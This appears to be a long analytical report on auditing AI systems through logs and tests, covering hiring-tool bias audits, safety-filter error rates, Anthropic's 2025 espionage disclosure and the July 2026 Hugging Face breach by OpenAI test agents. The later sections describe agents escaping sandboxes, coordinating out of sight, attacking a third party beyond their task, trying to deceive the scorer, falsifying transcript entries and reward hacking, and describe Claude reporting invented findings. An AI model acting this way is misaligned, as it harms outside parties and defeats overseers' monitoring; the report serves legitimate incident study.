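No ordinary log can supply this comparison, because each applicant sends the CV once, under one name.

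### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

The selection-rate example measures unequal outcomes, while the paired test measures unequal treatment of applicants who differ only in the signal the evaluator changed. A screening system can produce either kind of inequality without the other.

Suppose the tool passes every applicant with five years of unbroken employment and rejects the rest. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B meet that rule, the ratio is again 0.33. The paired test finds no difference, because changing the names doesn't affect who passes. Whether such a rule is lawful would depend largely on whether the job requires it. Jill Hughes, one of the *Mobley* plaintiffs, makes a claim of roughly this kind, that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, as signs of ill health.

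Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A are qualified, and 240 of 1,000 in group B. The tool passes all the qualified people in group A but rejects 40 of those in group B, one in six, because of their names. Each group ends up with 200 passes and a selection rate of 20%, so the ratio between the rates is 1.0 despite the bias. A paired test would expose it.

Workday's public defence addresses only one of the two measures. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson said that the software assesses whether applicants are qualified and takes no account of their race, age or disability. If true, this is a good answer to a charge of unequal treatment, but the surviving claims concern outcomes, and a tool that looks only at qualifications can still produce a ratio of 0.33. The spokesperson also said that Workday tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected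 groups, but outsiders cannot see the tests.

### Experiments on language models that read CVs

Three experiments from 2025 applied the paired idea to language models. None tested Workday's tools, and their results do not agree.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The researchers randomised the race and gender that each CV suggested. Women received higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men received lower scores. They estimated that, at a given pass mark, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

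In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two matched CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman about 57% of the time. When the models rated each CV on its own, women's average scores were higher by a negligible amount.

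Both of Rozado's results can be true of the same model, because even a very slight preference can decide the choice between two equally good CVs but may change a rating on a ten-point scale by only a small fraction of a point. Using a model to rank candidates and interviewing the top few is closer to the forced choice, while setting a pass mark is closer to the rating. An operator therefore has to test the tool in the way its recruiters use it.

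Earlier work suggested that a simple instruction to avoid bias could remove it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details to the prompt that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% then appeared in interview rates, and the instruction no longer removed them. The gaps favoured women over men and Black candidates over White ones.

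All three experiments found a preference for women, but their results on race conflict. An, Huang and colleagues found Black men at a disadvantage, while Karvonen and Marks found that Black candidates had an advantage. The models, prompts and tasks all differed, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered. A published result for one model and one prompt is a poor guide to another, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. An operator that relied on any of the three to predict its own tool's behaviour could get even the direction of the bias wrong.

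Most of Rozado's models tended to pick whichever candidate came first in the prompt. An operator that keeps its prompts can check for this without demographic data by counting how often the first candidate wins when the order is random. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race or gender from details such as the candidate's college. The resulting bias did not show in the reasoning the models wrote out, so a reviewer looking for prejudice in the logged reasoning would have missed it.

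### The bias audit in New York City

New York City requires some employers to publish selection rates. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026) summarises the duties, which have applied since July 5, 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations.

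Under the city's rules, the auditor of a tool that selects candidates divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The result is called an impact ratio, and it would be 0.33 in the constructed example. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

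The audit uses historical data from the tool's operation, or test data if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The law in effect turns a production log into an evaluation by adding group data and a comparison. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, described the aim as accounting for how these systems behave "toward the actual population of job seekers".

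The audit has considerable gaps:

- It does not cover age or disability, so it could not have tested the claim of the 15,000 people in the *Mobley* collective.
- It has no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and go on using the tool, although it may be giving evidence to a future plaintiff.
- It does not include a paired test, so the tool that rejected 40 qualified people in group B would get a perfect score.
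- The rules count a tool as substantially assisting a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that the law does not apply.

Compliance appears to have been low from the start. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may not use an automated screening tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring its duties.

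The city's enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, has had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the Comptroller's team looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one. These instances are only potential violations, but close calls would not easily explain so large a difference on the same companies.

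The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants in those cases are often unaware of the tool and so do not know to complain. A Reuters report cites experts who think there have been few lawsuits partly because applicants do not know that employers use the software (Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*). The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

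### Production logs with group data

An employer that lawfully holds group data can learn things from its own logs that a laboratory test would miss. The 500 CVs in a paired test may include no career breaks, foreign degrees or applicants in their sixties, and the test usually examines only the tool's output. The log covers the actual applicants, the job descriptions and settings used and, if it extends far enough, what recruiters did with the scores. Name-swap tests would not detect the rule about five years of unbroken employment, but its effect would appear in the first month's selection rates.

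Logs can also show when a gap opens. A company that calculates selection rates every month can notice that group B's rate fell just after a new version of the tool arrived, and then run a paired test on both versions to see whether the names matter. A low ratio can also be due to chance. If 10 of 50 applicants pass in one group and 7 of 50 in another, the ratio is 0.70, below the guideline, but the difference is less than one standard deviation. The employer would have to combine data from several months or similar jobs before drawing a conclusion.

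Many employers and vendors do not have the group data needed to check for bias, for good reasons. Applicants may fear that a question about ethnicity or disability will count against them, and a database that links names to answers can leak or be seen by the recruiters it is meant to check. In the European Union, data protection law treats ethnic origin and health as special categories that organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Hiring tools are high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Employers in the United States commonly ask applicants to identify their race and sex voluntarily and keep the answers from the people who make hiring decisions, but applicants who decline to answer may differ from those who reply.

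Workday, the defendant in *Mobley*, stores the applications, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential personal data unless a court orders it to. In 2025 Lin thought that this exception would probably let Workday get the data it needed to notify applicants, and that graduation years could often stand in for age. In May 2026, however, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had meanwhile told them to ask Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

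Beeler also denied access to Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose was legal advice. But she ordered Workday to hand over the workforce demographic reports it files with the government, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring. Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that the results stay confidential. Confidentiality may encourage firms to test more candidly, but it also means a vendor can say it tests for bias when nobody outside can check the results.

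Estimating group membership from other details avoids asking applicants, but it distorts the measurement. Some of the *Mobley* plaintiffs left signs of their age off their applications, so a proxy based on graduation year would miss them. A proxy that covers everyone still misclassifies some people. Suppose it puts 20% of each group in the constructed example into the wrong one, regardless of whether they passed. The 1,000 people labeled as group A would then be 800 from group A and 200 from group B, of whom 240 + 20 = 260 passed. Of the 1,000 labeled as group B, 80 + 60 = 140 would have passed. The ratio would be 0.54 instead of 0.33, so the gap would look smaller than it is. New York City does not accept inferred or estimated demographic data in the audits it requires.

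An auditor can calculate selection rates without knowing who the applicants are, because the calculation needs only a group label and an outcome for each application. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* conceded that they did not need applicants' names. An employer can store the labels separately, have one analyst or an outside auditor match them to outcomes by a random code, and release only the totals. Small groups remain a problem, because a table that reports one disabled applicant for one job identifies that person to anyone who saw the applications.

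## Harmful use: safety filters and the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025

A single rejection shows little about whether a hiring tool is biased, but a single message can show harmful use, such as a request to the shop's assistant for instructions on making a nerve agent. Many operators therefore run a safety filter on every request, and often on every answer too. These filters work best on text that is obviously harmful, but the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 consisted largely of requests that did not look harmful.

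### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A safety filter usually scores each text, for example from 0 to 1, using a language model trained on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If the score is above a threshold, the operator's software blocks the text, sends it to a reviewer or records an alert.

No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because a novelist researching a poisoning and a poisoner may write almost the same sentence. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose an operator receives one million requests a month, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. With invented error rates, three settings of the same filter might perform like this:

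| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 5% | 980 | 49,950 | 20 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 400 | 37.5% |

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. In the middle row, the filter catches 90% of the 1,000 harmful requests, which gives 900 true alarms and 100 misses. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which gives 9,990 false alarms. Precision is 900/(900 + 9,990), or 8.3%, so about eleven alarms in twelve are false. Most alarms are false despite the filter's low error rates because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

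If the operator blocks everything the filter flags, it refuses 9,990 legitimate requests a month. If staff review each alarm for one minute, they need more than 180 hours a month. A common compromise is to have a slower, more expensive checker review only the flagged texts. If that checker had the same error rates as the filter and its mistakes were independent, it would leave 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 89%. But misses would rise from 100 to 190. The gain in precision would probably be smaller in practice, since the filter and the checker are likely to misjudge the same borderline texts.

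Accuracy, the share of all texts that a filter classifies correctly, is a poor measure when harmful texts are this rare. The filter in the middle row is 99.0% accurate, while a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Reviewers can count the false alarms by reading the flagged requests. The 100 misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among the 989,110 requests that the filter passed. If staff read 1,000 of those at random, they would have about a 10% chance of finding even one miss. Operators therefore usually estimate misses by sending the filter harmful texts written or collected for the purpose. The estimate depends on how closely those texts resemble what attackers will send.

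### Filters on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the new prompts, which did not come from public datasets. The paper gives the gap in accuracy between public and new prompts as 57.2 percentage points, which puts accuracy on the public prompts at about 91%. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the test prompts were new, so the low accuracy on them reduced the overall score by only about six points.

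The filter did worse on the new prompts than a coin toss would have, so it was probably making the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The paper suggests that it had fitted the style of public benchmarks too closely, or that its training data had included some of the test prompts. The paper also reports that two other filters sometimes wrote harmful content, such as disinformation articles, instead of classifying the prompt.

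*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses a stricter test for over-familiarity. Its benchmark contains 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. The researchers merged two similar datasets for the main test, leaving 17, of which six contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. A classifier could therefore do well on 11 of the 17 by recognising each dataset's style, without recognising malice at all. The usual method trains on some prompts from every dataset and tests on the rest, so it would not expose this shortcut. The researchers therefore also train on all but one dataset and test on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. This is closer to what happens when attackers change their methods.

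A filter's precision also depends on the mix of prompts. The filter in the middle row above would have a precision of 98.8% on a test set that is 47% malicious, compared with 8.3% on the operator's traffic. Its error rates are the same on both, so a buyer should ask for the error rates and work out the precision for its own traffic.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark published in September, reports the two kinds of error separately. The last three columns below apply its error rates to the same imaginary million requests:

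| Filter | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 498 | 37,962 | 1.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 655 | 47,952 | 1.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 891 | 130,869 | 0.7% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 833 | 186,813 | 0.4% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% | 818 | 328,671 | 0.2% |

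Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms than this, because benchmarks tend to contain more borderline texts than customers send. Still, the worked example's 1% false-alarm rate looks optimistic beside these results. Among the first three filters, those with fewer misses had more false alarms, which is the usual trade-off. Aegis made more errors of both kinds than WildGuard, so an operator can sometimes gain more by changing the filter than by moving its threshold.

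Researchers disagree about whether a specialised filter is better than a general-purpose model told to act as one. In July 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that capable general models with a very simple prompt consistently beat specialised commercial products. It judged none of the five products it tested good enough for high-stakes settings. A benchmark with a related name, *BELLS-O* (2026), gives a more mixed picture:

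- On ordinary content moderation, specialised filters detected as much as the leading general models and were faster.
- On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, general models did better.
- On prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will process, two specialised detectors were ahead.

Newer and larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching noticeably more harm. *Safety-Flag* may make general models look worse partly because it averages over all those it tested, whereas an operator would pick one of the best.

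A filter can also look better than it is if nobody tests it on enough harmless text. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that a defence called SmoothLLM performed poorly on harmless prompts, a weakness its original evaluation had not revealed.

### The campaign in Anthropic's records

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a hacking campaign that had used Claude Code. The report attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

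People chose the targets, and software the group had built then divided each attack into smaller technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. The group also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Security companies routinely do many of these tasks for clients, such as scanning a network for weaknesses, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions, such as whether to move from scanning a system to breaking into it. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimates perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

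Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads its team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, described the detection to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that December. Anthropic runs classifiers for cyberattacks and pattern-matching rules in a format common among security teams. One of these systems raised an alert within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, and people then investigated.

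The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Counting the two weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign, some accounts could have stayed active for more than three weeks. A congressman asked Graham why detection had taken so long, and he answered that the group had put considerable resources into hiding its activity and had broken the attack into small parts that looked harmless.

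The sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered the alert. Investigators drew several other conclusions from patterns that no single request contained:

| Pattern | Conclusion Anthropic drew |
|---|---|
| Thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second | Software was directing Claude, with little human involvement |
| Large amounts of data going in and little text coming out | Claude was analysing stolen information, not writing explanations for a person to read |
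| Related tasks spread across many accounts | The accounts belonged to one campaign |
| Activity during Chinese working hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays | The operators were probably in China |

An operator could see the first two patterns and the working hours in telemetry, without reading any conversation. But telemetry would not have distinguished the campaign from a legitimate company that used Claude Code to analyse large files automatically. The working hours are weak evidence that the group was in China, because several other countries share its time zone, though the holidays rule out some of them. Graham said the attribution also rested on technical evidence about the group's infrastructure and on the choice of targets.

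Looking at many requests together makes a disguised attack easier to detect. Suppose a filter flags 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests that belong to such an attack. A single flag is weak evidence, because ordinary requests are so much more common. But if flags occur independently, an ordinary account has only about one chance in 300 of collecting five or more flags over 100 requests, while an account used for the attack has a 56% chance. A legitimate security tester might also trigger the filter 5% of the time, however, so the count can indicate the kind of work but not the intent behind it. In the GTG-1002 case, the activity was also spread over many accounts, so investigators had to connect them before they could see the whole pattern.

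The conversations could also be misleading. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Counting intrusions from Claude's own reports would therefore have produced too high a number. The attackers had to check its claims, and so did Anthropic before it could say how many of the roughly 30 attempts had succeeded.

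### Criticism of Anthropic's report

Security specialists complained that they could not check the report or do much with it. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the report contained no indicators of compromise (traces such as network addresses or file signatures that defenders can search for in their own systems). He added that the techniques were familiar and that existing tools could detect them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations, but the public still could not verify the account.

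Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the output was. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work illustrates her point. Anthropic based it on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, and it covers only tactical work during the attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. Counting that work would reduce Claude's share, perhaps by a lot.

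Anthropic also got a basic traffic figure wrong. Its post originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders did not have the data to find the error themselves.

Others doubted the company's motives or its account. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" (The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group said he does not believe attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can (TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*).

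Anthropic benefits when people see its models as powerful and its safety work as necessary, so it is reasonable to suspect the report of being advertising. But it is not pure advertising, since it describes Claude helping spies for up to two weeks before anyone at the company noticed, and often giving them false information. Tentler's objection is weaker than it looks, because the tasks were ordinary and the techniques, as Beaumont said, were already well known. The criticism of transparency is stronger. Graham's sworn testimony added detail, but it also came from Anthropic, which holds the records. The public evidence is stronger for the claim that a campaign took place than for the figures on how much of it the AI carried out.

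Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American service when it could have built its own system. She suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on private servers would not appear in any provider's records. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude.

### Capability tests and the record of misuse

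A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when instructed to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyberattacks in controlled environments. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

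In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a difference between three and six successes in ten attempts would arise by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before, so the improvement was probably real. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change an estimate of its capability.

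The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, so the results could overstate what the model would achieve against a well-defended company. The networks had no active defenders and often lacked normal security tools, and the model started with network access and faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results could also understate what a patient attacker with more money could do with the model, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expected scores to rise with a larger budget.

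AISI's scores would be the same however many customers were using the model for espionage. In 2025 Anthropic had evidence from both tests and monitoring. Its evaluations had shown the cyber skills of AI models doubling in six months, and Graham's team had watched the models go from failing most basic tasks to beating people in some competitions. These tests gave the company good reason to expect attacks but could not show who was attacking, when, or through which accounts. The alert in September came from monitoring. Both AISI's tests and the campaign concern attacks that people ordered, unlike the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which AI agents carried out without being told to attack.

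A lack of visible misuse is only weak evidence that a model is not capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who argue that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but safeguards may have stopped attackers, few skilled groups may have tried, defenders may have coped, or attacks may have succeeded undetected. AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them a year later. A provider whose customers never tried such tasks would not have seen that change in its logs.

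## An AI agent's own actions: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, whereas people chose the targets of the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, in which an agent gets a program with a known security weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. OpenAI ran the test without the safety filters and instructions of its commercial products to measure the most its models could do.

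Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The sandboxes shared an internal server from which agents could install software. Agents found weaknesses in this server that gave them a route to the internet, and they also used the server as a message board.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | Agents obtain administrator rights on the package server |
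| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the test, which they allow to continue |
| July 4 to 7 | The agents' activity brings down the server; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
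| July 20 | OpenAI connects the breach with its agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the connection |
| August 26 | OpenAI and independent investigators publish their reports |

The independent investigators were two employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and one of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

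### Hugging Face's records

Hugging Face found the intrusion through a combination of signals in its security telemetry, where a language model helps separate real warnings from noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used more than 17,000 recorded events to establish what the attacker had reached and which credentials it had taken.

The company still did not know which model was behind the attack. It suggested either a commercial model whose safety training the attacker had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong, because the events did not show whether the agent was working for a criminal or taking a developer's test.

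Hugging Face later recovered more, reconstructing about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Much of the reconstruction came from logs that the agents had left in a sandbox they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal. Hugging Face could match those logs with its own, but an operator whose attacker leaves no such logs would have only its own side of the traffic.

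Even this fuller record gave a misleading picture of the attacker. There were hundreds of agents, with coordinators that assigned work to the others, but Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, told Fortune (2026) that "the agent" wasn't trying to break things and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The transcripts give some support to his impression of caution. One agent found a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and decided not to use it that way, though it carried on with the attack.

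Hugging Face could also have drawn the wrong conclusion from the records about why the attack faded. Around 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the first group's runs, but they could not identify it.

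Safety filters also hindered the investigation. When Hugging Face sent the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests. The commands were dangerous, but Hugging Face was trying to stop the attack. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI had run the attacking agents with the equivalent filters turned off.

### The alerts at OpenAI

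OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the breach. In late May an internal team observed an agent using a message board and getting internet access that the rules did not allow. On June 27, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The responders advised that the test did not need to stop.

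After the server failed on July 4, responders found that agents had gained control of it. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had found another way out by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

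The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, six days after the last attack on Hugging Face. It flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, where agents were still extending their access. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and reported them so that Hugging Face could revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this report, because Hugging Face had already revoked credentials on the list while responding to its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

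The cause became clear from the match between the two companies' records. Hugging Face had the server's address, but an address is weak evidence because attackers often work through other people's machines. OpenAI had a record of its agents misbehaving internally, but at first it had no sign that this was connected to the breach.

### Transcripts and the agents' motive

According to the July announcement, the agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers so that they could pass the test. OpenAI's August report still describes them as looking for solutions online.

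Wijk and colleagues read the motive differently. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they had little need to steal answers. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer, the software that marks the test, to examine their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended weakness. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

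An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour fits this account. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. The stronger evidence for their reading is that the agents already had a way to produce the flags.

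The reasoning also shows that agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

Transcripts are also imperfect evidence because some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious trials, but the investigators cannot rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible if the investigators received a different kind of record from those logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The reports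 came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing model's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. A second review suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. Other LLM judges used to monitor agents could make similar mistakes.

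### What the test scores missed

ExploitGym's scores show whether an agent returned the correct flag. OpenAI's version did not check how the agent had obtained the flag. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, when they could have submitted the flags they had worked out and received full marks.

OpenAI could at least have seen from the scores that many tasks were unsuitable. No model had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some were probably impossible. These tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent would have received a zero whether it gave up on an impossible task or broke into another company's servers without finding a solution.

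Successful answers may be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than the number no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high or models have received credit for some of these tasks in another way, and the scores alone cannot show which.

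Scores that ignore how an agent got its result cause further damage when developers use them in training. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of cheating had increased, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems.

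### Why single requests are not enough

As in the espionage campaign, many of the agents' actions would look harmless on their own:

| Action | Seen alone | Seen with the other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to the package server | Looks like routine software installation | Passes a message to agents that should be isolated |
| Reads a public dataset | Ordinary research | Collects data that other agents have taken from Hugging Face's servers |
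| Signs in with a working credential | An authorised user | Uses a stranger's credential that another agent found online |
| Proposes a change to some code | Ordinary software development | Uses stolen access to run the agent's own commands |

To judge the sign-in, a monitor has to know what the task permits and where the credential came from. That information may be thousands of steps earlier in the trace or in another agent's trace, as it was when one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them for the others. OpenAI describes another agent that read stolen data from a public dataset without accessing the servers it came from, so even a complete transcript of that agent would not contain the break-in.

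An agent can also move gradually from acceptable actions to unacceptable ones. On the first evening, posts on the message board were mostly questions and requests for help. Many agents then worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and by the afternoon of July 11 most were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A monitor that sampled only the first few steps would have missed most of the harmful activity.

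Reading every transcript is expensive. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That comes to roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covers their work on the message board and several experiments. An operator can reserve full review for sequences that contain a warning sign, such as an unexpected network connection, a new administrator account or a credential from outside the task.

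A model's written reasoning can add evidence of intent. The agents were very open in theirs, even when discussing how to falsify their actions. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on this reasoning may have contributed. Customers often have less evidence than OpenAI because they may not be able to see the reasoning, as the Claude Code dispute showed.

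### When a model recognises a test

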